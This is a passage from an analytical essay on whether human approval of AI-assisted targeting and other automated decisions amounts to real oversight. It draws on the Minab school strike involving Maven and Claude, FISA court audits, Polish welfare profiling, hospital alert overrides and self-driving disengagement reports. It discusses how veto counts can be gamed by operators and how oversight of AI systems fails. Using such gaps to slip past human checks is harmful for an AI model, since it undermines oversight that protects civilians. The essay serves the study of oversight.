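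The Israeli military rejected this account. It denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists, described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently examine whether each target is lawful. In December 2024 the Washington Post reported further on the military's AI tools, including internal arguments about the quality of the intelligence they produced. The military told the Post that an officer must sign off on recommendations and that the tools had made targeting more accurate.

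The two accounts differ partly because the military described what its rules require, while the officers described what they did. A signature satisfies the rule whether the officer spent 20 seconds or an hour on the name. Records of how long officers spent on each name and what material they opened would do much to settle the dispute, but the military hasn't published any.

The six people who chose to speak to a journalist may have had worse experiences than their colleagues. Their account is good evidence that some approvals were rubber stamps, but weaker evidence of how many were.

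### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike that killed* (2026) reports that the monitoring group Airwars identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children. The US government had not formally accepted responsibility at the time of the article, and President Trump said, "I don't think it was us." But sources told CNN that a damage assessment within a week of the strike indicated that the US was responsible.

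The school had once been part of a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images showed a fence and a separate entrance by 2016, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In 2019 an American analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The building therefore stayed in the database as a naval facility. A US official told the Associated Press that the people who developed the targets didn't know it was a school.

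People had several opportunities to catch the mistake. In a letter to the defence secretary, the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) complained that the military kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target after the analyst's warning. Former officials interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) said that reviewers normally look at a target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, though they were describing common practice rather than this particular strike.

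These repeated approvals gave little more assurance than one if every reviewer relied on the same database entry. Albergotti's sources said reviewers with old information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new images with old ones.

The images may have shown signs that the building was a school, and a careful reviewer with enough time might have noticed them. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the images were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019, some three years after the fence and the separate entrance appeared. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, adds that a playground and sports markings had also been visible for years.

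### Maven's part in the strike

The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence and helps staff plan strikes. Commanders can use it to generate lists of targets by type and rank them by importance, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The system also used Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Humans still had to approve the strikes.

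At first, officials mostly blamed people. They told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources said the same, and argued that software could have prevented the error, since even an internet search would have found the school.

In July, Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. His sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab reported that the warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

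In September, Bloomberg described the findings of an unreleased Pentagon inquiry, citing officials involved in it. The officials blamed a series of preventable failures, including overreliance on AI, according to Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports.

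The July and September accounts can both be true, even though commanders ignored a software warning in one and relied on software too much in the other. A system that produces targets much faster than before also produces more warnings, and a commander who wants targets quickly has a reason to accept the targets and skip the warnings. Neither account requires Maven to have malfunctioned. It could have processed a false database entry exactly as its designers intended.

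Much of this comes from anonymous officials, and the Pentagon still hadn't released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). It seems well established that the target record was wrong, that at least one analyst had noticed, and that people approved the strike anyway. How much Maven contributed is still disputed.

The Minab strike fits the warning about approval buttons that Congress heard on 16 September 2026, as Oliverio reported. But the hearing was two days before Bloomberg published its account, so the testimony is better read as a general argument about approval than as new evidence about the strike.

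A veto would probably not have prevented the error. An operator with a few seconds to object would have seen the same label, "military facility", and perhaps the same old picture. Reviewers with a day or more didn't catch the error, even though they had to approve the strike rather than just not object to it.

### Selection by failure

These investigations started from disasters, so every operator in them had made an error or let one through. The catch rate among the investigated cases is zero because of how the cases were selected, however good the operators usually are.

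Investigating only the wrong strikes that went ahead makes operators look less attentive than they are. Suppose that a swarm operator who opens the picture catches 90% of errors, and one who doesn't catches none. If investigators count how often nobody had opened the picture before these strikes, they will find a higher share than among all the wrong strikes the swarm proposed, because operators who opened the picture stopped most of theirs.

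| Share of all pictures that operators open | Share of wrong strikes in which nobody opened the picture |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99% |
| 50% | 91% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 99% | 9% |

Even if operators open 90% of pictures, more than half of the investigated strikes will involve a picture that nobody opened. Finding an unopened picture in a single investigation is therefore weak evidence about the operators' habits, because it is only about twice as likely with operators who open 10% of pictures as with those who open 90%.

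Investigators also see only the failures that somebody notices. Minab drew attention because so many children died and video of the aftermath reached the outside world, even though Iran had shut down the internet and kept most foreign journalists out. A missile that hit an empty warehouse by mistake would probably have gone unnoticed. By 11 March the United States had hit 5,500 targets in Iran, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If 1% of those targets were chosen by mistake because of old records, that would be 55 mistakes. The real number could be much lower or higher, and it can't be estimated from one case.

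Comparing whole campaigns avoids some of these problems. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) analysed early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, which rose after the AI was introduced. But the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017 and carried out many more of them, so the software did not necessarily cause the rise.

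Armed forces could learn more by investigating errors that operators caught. The false alarm at NORAD in 1979 is one of the few well-documented examples. Investigating each of Patriot's close calls in 1991 could have shown what the software got wrong and how the crew noticed, 12 years before a mistaken shootdown killed anyone. The Army seems to have taken the lack of a shootdown as a sign that the system worked.

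### Blame and hindsight

Knowing the outcome changes how investigators see a decision. Once they know that a track was an F/A-18, every odd reading seems like a clue, and it's hard to remember how many real missiles also produced odd readings. Similarly, to judge whether reviewers should have noticed the playground in Minab, investigators would want to know how many genuine military sites on the list also had sports pitches.

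Investigations also serve several purposes, which Just Security says include preventing future harm, redress for victims, military discipline and public confidence. These purposes can conflict. An operator who may face a reprimand has good reason to claim they checked the target carefully, and a commander may prefer an explanation that blames one careless officer. The software company and the people who used its product would each rather blame the other.

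The most useful parts of an investigation are often those that don't depend on anyone's memory or motives: what was on the screen, which mode the weapon was in, when the order came and what other information was available. In the F/A-18 case, those facts are enough to show that a human order didn't amount to consent, whether or not the reprimand was justified.

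## Civilian institutions where objection rates were audited

Auditors can start from ordinary decisions that nobody objected to, whereas accident investigators start from a decision that went wrong. Auditors have done this at some civilian institutions, including an American court that almost never refuses a request, and have published what they found.

### The surveillance court that refused nothing

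The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether US agencies may wiretap or search people suspected of working for a foreign power. Only the government appears before it. In 2013 the government made 1,655 applications, of which 1,588 asked for electronic surveillance. The court denied none of those 1,588, according to the *2013 Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Report*. It had last refused an application in 2009, according to Benton Institute's *Surveillance orders declined in 2013* (2014).

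Critics called the court a rubber stamp. Its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, replied that the official figures count only final applications. His *July 29, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* described what usually happens before an application is final.

1. The government sends the court a draft, normally at least seven days before it wants a ruling.
2. A lawyer on the court's staff checks the draft against the law, telephones the Justice Department with questions and writes the judge an analysis of its weaknesses.
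3. The judge forms a preliminary view, and the lawyer passes it on.
4. The government adds information, narrows its request, asks for a hearing, files the application unchanged or drops it.
5. The judge rules on whatever the government has filed.

A government that knows a judge will refuse its application has little reason to file it, so even a strict court would refuse few applications. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had only just begun to count the changes it caused when Walton (2013) reported the first result in October 2013. Between July and September, 24.4% of matters submitted underwent substantive changes because of the court's questions or actions, not counting corrections of typing errors.

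| What people counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Applications for electronic surveillance denied, 2013 | 0 of 1,588 |
| Applications officially listed as modified, 2013 | 34 of 1,655 (2.1%) |
| Matters substantively changed because of the court, July to September 2013 | 24.4% |

The periods and the sets of cases differ somewhat, but most of the gap probably comes from different definitions of an objection. Walton acknowledged that it can be "a judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone caused it. The law professor Stephen Vladeck told CIO that the figure was "practically useless" unless one knew what kind of pushback it represented.

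Vladeck had a point, because a court might change a quarter of the applications it receives either because it is strict or because the drafts are so bad that even a lax court has to send many back. The 24.4% rate is good evidence that somebody read the applications, but it doesn't show how many flawed ones were approved, which is the court's equivalent of the errors that operators miss.

Walton also compared the court with judges who handle ordinary criminal wiretaps. Those judges refused only 5 of 13,593 applications from 2008 to 2012, or about one in 2,700. He meant this as a defence, though it is equally consistent with both kinds of judge being lenient. The comparison also leaves out that a defendant can sometimes challenge a criminal wiretap in court, while hardly anyone gets to challenge a foreign intelligence order.

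### What auditors found in approved applications

Many of the applications come from the FBI. In 2000 the court complained about errors in 75 of them. Since 2001 the FBI has required its agents to keep a "Woods File" for each application, with a document to support every factual claim. A supervisor must sign to confirm that the file is complete.

In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported serious errors in four applications to monitor one American. The court had approved all four, and the department later conceded that at least two had lacked a sufficient basis.

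To find out whether these four were unusual, Horowitz's auditors visited eight FBI offices and picked 29 approved applications out of more than 700. Horowitz (2020), in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*, reported that the FBI could not find the original file for four of the 29. All of the other 25 contained claims that the file contradicted or did not clearly support, with about 20 problems per application on average and about 65 in the worst one.

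The Justice Department, not the auditors, assessed for the court whether these problems mattered. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) reports that the department admitted 209 errors in 27 of the 29 applications. The department called four of them material, meaning that they could have influenced the judge, but maintained that none had undermined the case for surveillance. The FBI found the missing support for another 209 claims elsewhere in its records.

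In one of the material errors, the FBI told the court that a target had expressed support for an organisation, but omitted that the target had done so to provoke the police. In one error that the department considered immaterial, an application listed a target as returning from a country of particular concern to counterintelligence officers, although the file showed the target returning from a different continent. These classifications would be more reassuring if someone other than the applicant had decided which errors could have affected a judge's decision.

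### Why the audit told more than the refusals

The number of refusals rises only when a judge notices a problem. The judges rely on the government's word that its facts are sound, while the auditors compared those facts with the documents behind them. The auditors could therefore find errors that careful reading in court would not have exposed. One such error gave the wrong continent as the starting point of a trip, and even an attentive judge would have accepted it.

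This settles part of the rubber-stamp dispute. Walton was probably right that the court worked on the applications, but its approval was still a weak guarantee, as the critics said, because the errors weren't visible in the text it was checking. Similarly, a swarm operator can study a picture of a tank without learning that its crew has surrendered.

The audit also found a weakness that nobody could have inferred from the number of refusals. The supervisors who signed the files had generally left no evidence of how thoroughly they had checked them, so the inspector general recommended more rigorous supervision.

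The audit didn't establish how many approvals were wrong. Even if the department was right that all 29 applications still justified surveillance, and the auditors had drawn them at random, up to about 10% of all approvals could have been unjustified. But the auditors picked the 29 by judgement and may have picked worse cases than average. Four of the 29 files were missing (14%), whereas the FBI's own inventory of more than 7,000 applications found at least 183 missing or incomplete files (about 2.6%). The auditors also didn't check whether the FBI had left out relevant facts, which can mislead a judge even when every statement in an application is true.

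Some of this evidence had been available for years. Between 2014 and 2019, lawyers at the FBI and the Justice Department reviewed 42 applications from the same eight offices. They recorded about 390 problems in 39 of the applications, even though they had told the offices in advance which ones they would review. According to Horowitz, FBI headquarters tracked whether its offices had done their reviews but didn't analyse the combined results. An armed force could easily make the same mistake with planted errors, by checking that every unit runs the tests but not analysing the combined scores.

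### Polish clerks and the computed profile

In 2014 Poland's labour ministry introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Those in the third profile could get very little, and 38% of local labour offices offered no programme for them, according to Panoptykon Foundation's *E-government in the welfare state* (2016). A clerk interviewed the person and entered the answers, the software computed a profile, and the clerk could accept or change it.

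Clerks changed the profile in less than 1% of cases, according to official data cited by Mileszyk and Tarkowski (2020) in *Automating Society Report 2020*. Another published figure is below 4%. Mileszyk and Tarkowski conclude that a system can greatly influence decisions even if it only makes suggestions. That is likely, but the clerks also had other reasons to leave the profile unchanged.

The rules discouraged clerks from changing profiles. Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reports that clerks could change a profile only in exceptional circumstances, and had to justify rejecting the computer's choice but not accepting it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes a more general deterrent. People may fear the consequences of overriding a system that later proves to have been right. A clerk who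 accepts a wrong profile risks much less.

Clerks could also disagree without changing the profile. They entered the answers to 16 of the 24 questions themselves, and *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes how much personal judgement this took. For example, they had to choose a person's main obstacle to finding work from 22 fixed options. Panoptykon Foundation (2016) reported on the system using statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people. Niklas, who co-wrote that report, writes in *Profiling the unemployed* that many clerks treated the computer's decision as final, while others used it as one part of a broader assessment or adjusted the profile to match what the unemployed person expected.

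A clerk who wanted a different profile could pick a different answer, and the records would show that the clerk and the computer agreed. As with the surveillance court, the official objection rate left out changes people made before the decision was final. A swarm operator who steers a drone away from a farm before the drone announces an attack doesn't add to the veto count either.

Unlike the FBI's auditors, anyone auditing the approved profiles would have had no definition of a correct one. The ministry had set the program's thresholds to put 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others, without testing whether the profiles matched people's needs. In 2015 it changed the target to 70% and 15%, and estimated that this would affect the profiles of more than 10% of unemployed people. Clerks had changed less than 1% of profiles, but a new quota is a poor reason to call the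 old profiles wrong, so the difference doesn't show that clerks missed errors. It mainly shows that the profiles were too arbitrary for near-total agreement with them to mean much.

Unemployed people couldn't correct mistakes themselves, since they could ask for a new profile only if their circumstances had changed. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system on largely formal grounds, because the government had decided what data to use instead of parliament. The ruling did not settle whether the clerks had been rubber-stamping. The government scrapped the system in December 2019.

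### Hospital alerts and appropriate overrides

Hospitals have high override rates rather than low ones. When a doctor prescribes a drug, software may warn that the patient is allergic to it, that it interacts with another drug, or that the dose is too high for the patient's kidneys, but the doctor can override the warning. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

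These doctors' high override rate does not by itself show that they supervise the software well. They may override alerts because they have information about their patients that the software lacks, or because they see so many alerts that they dismiss them unread. An override is nominally a deliberate act, but after the fiftieth one in a day it may take no more thought than a swarm operator's failure to object.

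Researchers therefore stopped relying on the count and began to judge whether overrides were appropriate. In a 2014 study of outpatients, Karen Nanji and colleagues found that prescribers had overridden about 53% of 157,483 alerts. Reviewers checked the patients' records for a sample of these overrides and judged about half of them appropriate, but the share varied greatly between types of alert.

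| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% | 6 |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69 |

Prescribers overrode allergy and kidney alerts equally often, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts. A hospital that looked only at override rates would have had no reason to treat the two differently, even though it needed fewer allergy alerts and more attention to the kidney alerts.

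In a 2018 study of intensive care, Adrian Wong and colleagues checked whether "appropriate" was more than the reviewers' opinion by also looking at what happened to the patients. Reviewers judged 82% of the overrides appropriate. Actual or potential harm from a drug followed about 3 of every 100 appropriate overrides and about 17 of every 100 inappropriate ones, so the judgements were related to patient safety.

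These studies examined only the overrides and would miss a doctor's mistake in obeying a false warning and withholding a drug that the patient needs. The FBI's auditors looked only at approvals, so they couldn't tell whether the court had ever blocked justified surveillance. A unit that audits its swarm would need to sample both the vetoes and the strikes that went ahead.

High veto rates also need to be audited. A high rate doesn't by itself show independent judgment, since a crew that stopped half of its swarm's attacks could be vetoing every attack proposed after dark.

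### Green's review of oversight policies

Many governments require a person to supervise an algorithm without asking for evidence that the person can do it. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people cannot perform the oversight the policies expect. Green argued that the policies also do harm, because they make flawed algorithms seem acceptable and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. Green proposed that, before using an algorithm, agencies be required to show that it is appropriate and that their form of human oversight works, and then win public approval.

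That was a judgement on the evidence in 2021, and some later work supports it. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an online experiment in which people made predictions with advice from an algorithm or another person. Participants were more willing to choose the algorithm when they could adjust its recommendations, but their adjustments made the results less accurate. They were also less likely to intervene when a recommendation was badly wrong. These findings support Green's concern about false security.

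Other findings suggest that "unable" is too strong. In the aircraft experiment, bad advice misled West Point cadets less than half as often as civilians. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) found that the Polish clerks' oversight depended on policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, most of which an institution can change. The EDPS shares many of Green's doubts but still thinks oversight can work if institutions design it carefully.

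EDPS also recommends that where people rely heavily on a system's suggestions, the institution should presume that the system is deciding by itself. A commander who applied this rule to a swarm would assess the weapon as if it had no operator until tests showed that the operator catches errors. This seems right to me even if Green is too pessimistic, because the only burden on a good crew is being tested.

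### What carries over to weapons

| | Surveillance court | Polish job centres | Hospital alerts | Drone swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to object | About a week | An interview | Usually seconds | Usually seconds |
| Undoing a mistake | Agents can stop listening but can't forget what they heard | A new profile, though not the lost months | Often possible until the patient takes the drug | Impossible after the strike |
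| Appeal by the person affected | Rare, as few targets find out | Only after a change in circumstances | The patient can question the prescription | None before the strike |
| Evidence for an auditor | The FBI's file | No agreed standard of a correct profile | The patient's record | Stored footage, and sometimes the wreck |

Walton's defence depends on having time before the ruling. The court could change a quarter of its cases because it had about a week between draft and ruling, but a veto window of a few seconds is too short for such an exchange. An armed force could still argue that it removes most bad targets earlier, when commanders choose the area and the type of vehicle. That may well be true, but the force should then count those earlier changes, as the court eventually did, and accept that they don't show what operators do once an attack is announced.

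The surveillance court is the closest match to autonomous weapons supervision when it comes to appeals. Its targets seldom learn that they were targets, so their complaints could not have exposed the errors in their files, and someone inside the government had to look for them. Complaints from the victims of a mistaken strike can't be relied on to expose errors either, whereas hospitals can discover some errors when patients return.

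An audit can sometimes lead a hospital to correct a prescription before it harms the patient, but an audit of strikes can only protect people who might be targeted later. This is a reason to test operators before they supervise live weapons.

An audit can be useful even if the auditors can't establish the truth about each target. The FBI's auditors never found out whether any of the 29 targets was really a spy. They checked whether each claim matched the evidence the FBI had at the time. An armed force could likewise compare the label on each target with the images, maps and reports it held before the strike, without sending anyone to the wreck. It would have to store that material when the attack is announced. Four of the 29 FBI cases couldn't be audited because nobody had kept the file.

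This kind of audit would especially suit lists of fixed targets, because auditors can do it before anyone attacks the targets. A random sample of a few dozen entries from the American target database would probably have missed the school in Minab, but it might have shown how many other entries relied on seven-year-old images.

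## Veto counts as an official measure of oversight

No law or military rule in force seems to judge human supervision by a veto rate. The main texts require that people be able to oversee a machine, but they don't name a measure of whether people actually do. Officials who have to report something may well use the number they already have, which for a supervised weapon is the number of vetoes in the log.

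### What the rules require

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security, this phrase has no agreed definition. In 2016 the US mission to the UN said it was deliberately vague because the right level changes with the environment in which a weapon operates. That is a good reason not to fix one level for every weapon, but it doesn't explain why there is no unit of measurement, since the right dose of a drug also varies between patients and doctors still prescribe it in milligrams.

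The directive sets more exacting requirements for machines than for people. It makes a senior official responsible for metrics for assessing reliability and for minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The Department of Defense requires the armed services to certify operators' training. Before a weapon is fielded, three officials must also verify that the screens, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated to allow" people to exercise judgement. That demonstration could include planted errors for operators to catch, but the directive doesn't mention a catch rate or any other score for operators.

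Adding one wouldn't require a new principle, because the directive already lists human error and faulty human-machine interaction among the causes of failure. The 90-day review that the White House ordered should have ended by late October 2026, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a revised text.

A UN group of government experts has been negotiating over autonomous weapons for years. Its 2025 drafts called for human judgement and control suited to the context, and for measures to reduce automation bias in operators. Just Security notes that disagreement about definitions has slowed the talks. Even if states adopt the clause on automation bias, an army could comply by lecturing its operators on the subject without checking whether this changed their behaviour.

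Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output, stop them and stay aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes, and Article 14 doesn't set a share of errors that overseers should catch. In 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor called for standard metrics of how well human oversight performs, and warned that without them oversight could become a formality.

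### A five-second minimum

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon makes a lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt.

The group bases the figure on a laboratory study of how quickly drivers of automated cars come to understand a traffic scene, and on a Canadian military report about telling friends from enemies. It concludes that people need at least about three seconds to build even a minimal understanding, and that time beyond about seven seconds adds little. But a driver mainly needs to see where the other cars are, whereas a swarm operator may have to open a map of friendly units or read a radio report, and five seconds is very little time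 for that.

The proposal also fits badly with the group's account of Patriot. The group argues that an operator with ten seconds or less can't process a recommendation and override it, so five seconds would also be too short. It also puts the Tornado crew's time at under ten seconds, but the British board of inquiry found that it was about a minute.

A minimum countdown for each engagement doesn't guarantee the operator that much time to review it. If six drones announce attacks at the same moment, every countdown can last five seconds and the operator still has less than a second per target. Congress could fix this by requiring announcements to queue, so that one operator received at most 12 a minute. The law would also have to define when the countdown starts, because if a picture takes three seconds to load, the operator may have only two seconds to look at it.

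The rule would still ban most attacks that happen too fast for anyone to stop, and inspectors could check compliance from the log. A commander who wanted faster attacks would have to justify them. Americans for Responsible Innovation itself says that time is not enough, and that operators also need training, a screen that shows the basis for a recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question the system's recommendations.

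The group also wants each AI system to come with a card listing its known failures and the settings where nobody should use it. The card would help a unit judge how many errors to expect. But neither measure would show whether operators who had five seconds used that time to check the target.

### The case against veto counts

Suppose the Pentagon went further and graded units by their veto rates. The case against doing so has four premises:

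1. A veto rate depends on how often the machine errs as well as on how well the operators check.
2. It counts a false veto the same as a correct one.
3. It varies with the mission even when the crew stays the same.
4. People can produce whatever rate earns a reward without supervising any better.

If these are true, a veto rate is a poor standard for supervision, and it gets worse once anything depends on it.

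The first two premises follow from the formula for the veto rate, which adds caught errors and false vetoes together. Auditors of civilian systems face the same problem. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises questions about whether the officers were using their own judgement. The other 5% doesn't answer those questions, because the officers may have been right or wrong to depart from the system.

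The mission can greatly change a crew's veto rate even when the crew does its job equally well. Suppose a crew catches 80% of errors and vetoes 0.05% of correct engagements wherever it works. On a road where 0.1% of announcements are wrong, its veto rate is about 0.13%. On a busier road where 2% are wrong, the rate is about 1.65%, nearly 13 times as high.

Doctrine can also make veto rates hard to compare between units. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) describe a bias towards the system in the US Army's use of Patriot and a bias towards the human in the Navy's use of Aegis. They trace such differences to doctrine, training and procedures. Two equally attentive crews might therefore have different veto rates because their services taught them to intervene at different points.

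Units would also need to count vetoes the same way. An operator who calls off a whole swarm while 12 attacks are pending has made one decision, but the log might record one veto or 12.

The fourth premise is an example of Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once authorities use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

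Suppose the Pentagon required a veto rate of 1% from a unit whose machine is wrong 1% of the time. An operator could comply by vetoing every hundredth announcement without looking at it. Over 10,000 engagements, this would stop about one of the 100 wrong attacks and 99 of the correct ones. An operator who cheated more carefully would veto attacks on tanks that another drone was sure to find a minute later, which would have almost no effect on the mission.

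Operators may adjust how often they veto even without a formal target. The EDPS describes a study in which the European Commission's research centre had 1,400 professionals make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when those interests were only implicit. A crew could similarly work out whether its commander wants more vetoes or fewer.

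An analyst who knew the error base rate and the false-veto rate could correct for the problems in the first three premises, but could then also calculate the catch rate and wouldn't need to grade units by vetoes. Such corrections don't work when operators invent vetoes. But Goodhart's law applies only when people have a reason to change the number, so this objection is much weaker when analysts use the count privately and it doesn't affect anyone's career.

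### California's disengagement reports

California has tried something similar with self-driving cars. For years, companies that tested them on public roads with a safety driver had to report their mileage and "disengagements" to the state every year. A disengagement meant that the car left autonomous mode because its technology had failed or the driver had to take over for safety. A driver who takes over does much the same thing as an operator who vetoes an attack.

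Journalists ranked the companies by miles per disengagement. A low rate of intervention therefore came to be seen as evidence of a good machine, which gave companies a reason to want a low rate.

The companies didn't all count the same things. Waymo replayed takeovers in simulation and left out those it judged unnecessary for safety. Apple at first counted nearly everything and reported roughly one disengagement per mile. During 2018 it began separately counting "important" disengagements, those that might have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation, and by that definition it had one about every 2,000 miles. Most of that difference must have come from the new definition, because the cars can't have improved nearly that much in a few months.

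The Chinese company Baidu went from about 206 miles per disengagement in 2018 to about 18,050 in 2019, which put it ahead of Waymo's figure of about 13,200. Baidu may have improved its software, chosen easier routes or changed what it counted. Its 2019 figure came from only six disengagements in about 108,000 miles. At Waymo's rate it would have had about eight, so chance could easily explain its lead.

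Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the self-driving company Cruise, argued in 2020 that disengagements aren't a meaningful signal of whether a car is ready for commercial use. Vogt wasn't a neutral critic, because Cruise was in the rankings, but the differences in counting support his point. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, raised the more serious concern that the measure could make testing more dangerous. If companies want few disengagements, their test drivers may hesitate to take over when they should.

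Regulators have since turned to other evidence. In 2021 the federal road safety agency began requiring reports of crashes involving automated vehicles. In 2025 California proposed replacing the disengagement reports with reports on system failures and collecting data on hard braking and vehicles that get stuck in traffic.

An armed force could follow this example by counting wrong strikes instead of vetoes, but it would have to look for the wrong strikes, because they are much easier to miss than serious car crashes.

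### What a veto count is good for

A veto count takes almost no effort to collect, covers every engagement and is available the same day, whereas an audit may take weeks. This makes the count useful for noticing sudden changes. If a unit normally has about ten vetoes a week, chance alone would produce 20 or more in less than one week in 250, and two or fewer about equally rarely. Either result would be a good reason to check whether the software, the targets or the crew had changed.

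Veto counts are much less useful when vetoes are very rare. A unit that averages one a month will have none in about 37% of months, even if nothing has changed. The count also can't reveal a failing machine if nobody is checking its targets.

A count of zero vetoes is informative when investigators already know that the machine makes many errors. For example, if an audit puts the error rate at 1%, 1,000 announcements without a veto are strong evidence that the operators catch less than about 30% of errors. Ghanem's comparison of the override rate with the machine's error rate can help expose operators who miss most errors, but it can't identify good ones.

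### Published sets of indicators

Ghanem and the EDPS both propose ways to check whether oversight works, Ghanem in software security and the EDPS in automated decisions that affect people's rights. The directive's requirements address some of the same issues.

| Question | Ghanem | EDPS | Department of Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people do the task? | Catch rate on planted faults without the machine's help | Audit of training | Certified training |
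| Do they have time? | Typical review time against the time allowed, and the length of the queue | Audit of whether they have enough time and information | No minimum time |
| Do they rely on the machine too much? | Catch rate on planted faults over time, and override rate against the machine's error rate | Audit of how far they follow the machine uncritically | No measure |
| What got past them? | Audit of a sample | Review of a sample | Data collection after fielding, with no measure of missed errors |

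Ghanem's indicators are the easiest to use because most produce a number. He also wants drills that measure how long it takes to stop the system, which would suit a swarm well. The EDPS puts more weight on causes, such as badly designed screens or a workplace that discourages objections. These are harder to score, but they help explain a bad result. Neither Ghanem nor the EDPS has shown in an experiment that units which score well on the whole set of indicators make fewer mistakes.

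Ghanem's list of indicators for human reviewers also has no false-veto rate, although his test sets for comparing a machine with its checker include items without faults.

### A workable set for a swarm

Five indicators would cover most of what a commander needs to know about a swarm and its operators.

| Indicator | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Error base rate | Investigators from outside the unit judge a random sample of announcements, including vetoed ones |
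| Catch rate | Testers plant errors of several kinds |
| False-veto rate | Investigators review the vetoes, and testers plant correct targets that look wrong |
| Errors among unvetoed engagements | Reviewers who can't see the machine's label judge a random sample |
| Time available against time needed | The log shows how long operators have for each announcement, and trials without a time limit show how long a proper check takes |

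Investigators who review every veto and a random sample of the unvetoed engagements can estimate the error base rate without drawing a separate sample. They may want to review a larger share of the risky strikes, as the EDPS recommends for automated decisions in general. A unit that checks every strike near houses and one in 20 elsewhere must give the other strikes more weight when it estimates the overall error rate, or the estimate will mostly reflect the strikes near houses.

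Two hypothetical units each announce 10,000 engagements in a quarter and veto 40 of them. Testers also give each unit 200 planted errors and 100 correct targets that look wrong.

| | Well-supervised unit | Rubber-stamping unit |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rate | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Planted errors caught | 170 of 200 (85%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Correct but odd-looking targets vetoed | 12 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
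| Real vetoes that proved right | 34 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Errors found in 1,000 unvetoed engagements | 1 | 27 |
| Estimated error base rate | 0.4% | 3% |
| Estimated false-veto rate | 0.06% | 0.10% |
| Time available per announcement | 25 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Time a proper check takes | 12 seconds | 12 seconds |

The rubber-stamping unit does better on the odd-looking targets because it vetoes almost nothing. That result would be reassuring only if the unit also had a high catch rate.

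Its audit found 27 errors in 1,000 unvetoed engagements, which implies about 270 in all, so the operators stopped 30 of roughly 300 real errors, or 10%. They also caught 10% of the planted errors. The likely reason, shown in the last two rows, is that the operators have seven seconds for a check that takes 12. The commander should therefore slow the announcements or add people before blaming anyone. If the catch rate stayed at 10% with enough time, the commander should then look at the screen, the training and the crew's habits.

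The audit is much less useful for the well-supervised unit. One error in 1,000 implies about ten in all, which would mean the operators caught 34 of 44, or 77%. But because this estimate rests on a single error, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 99%. The planted errors give a narrower range of 79% to 90%, provided they resemble the real ones.

Ghanem's "coincident-failure ratio" offers a way to test that condition. He uses it to find out whether a program that checks code shares the blind spots of the program that wrote it. For a swarm it would be:

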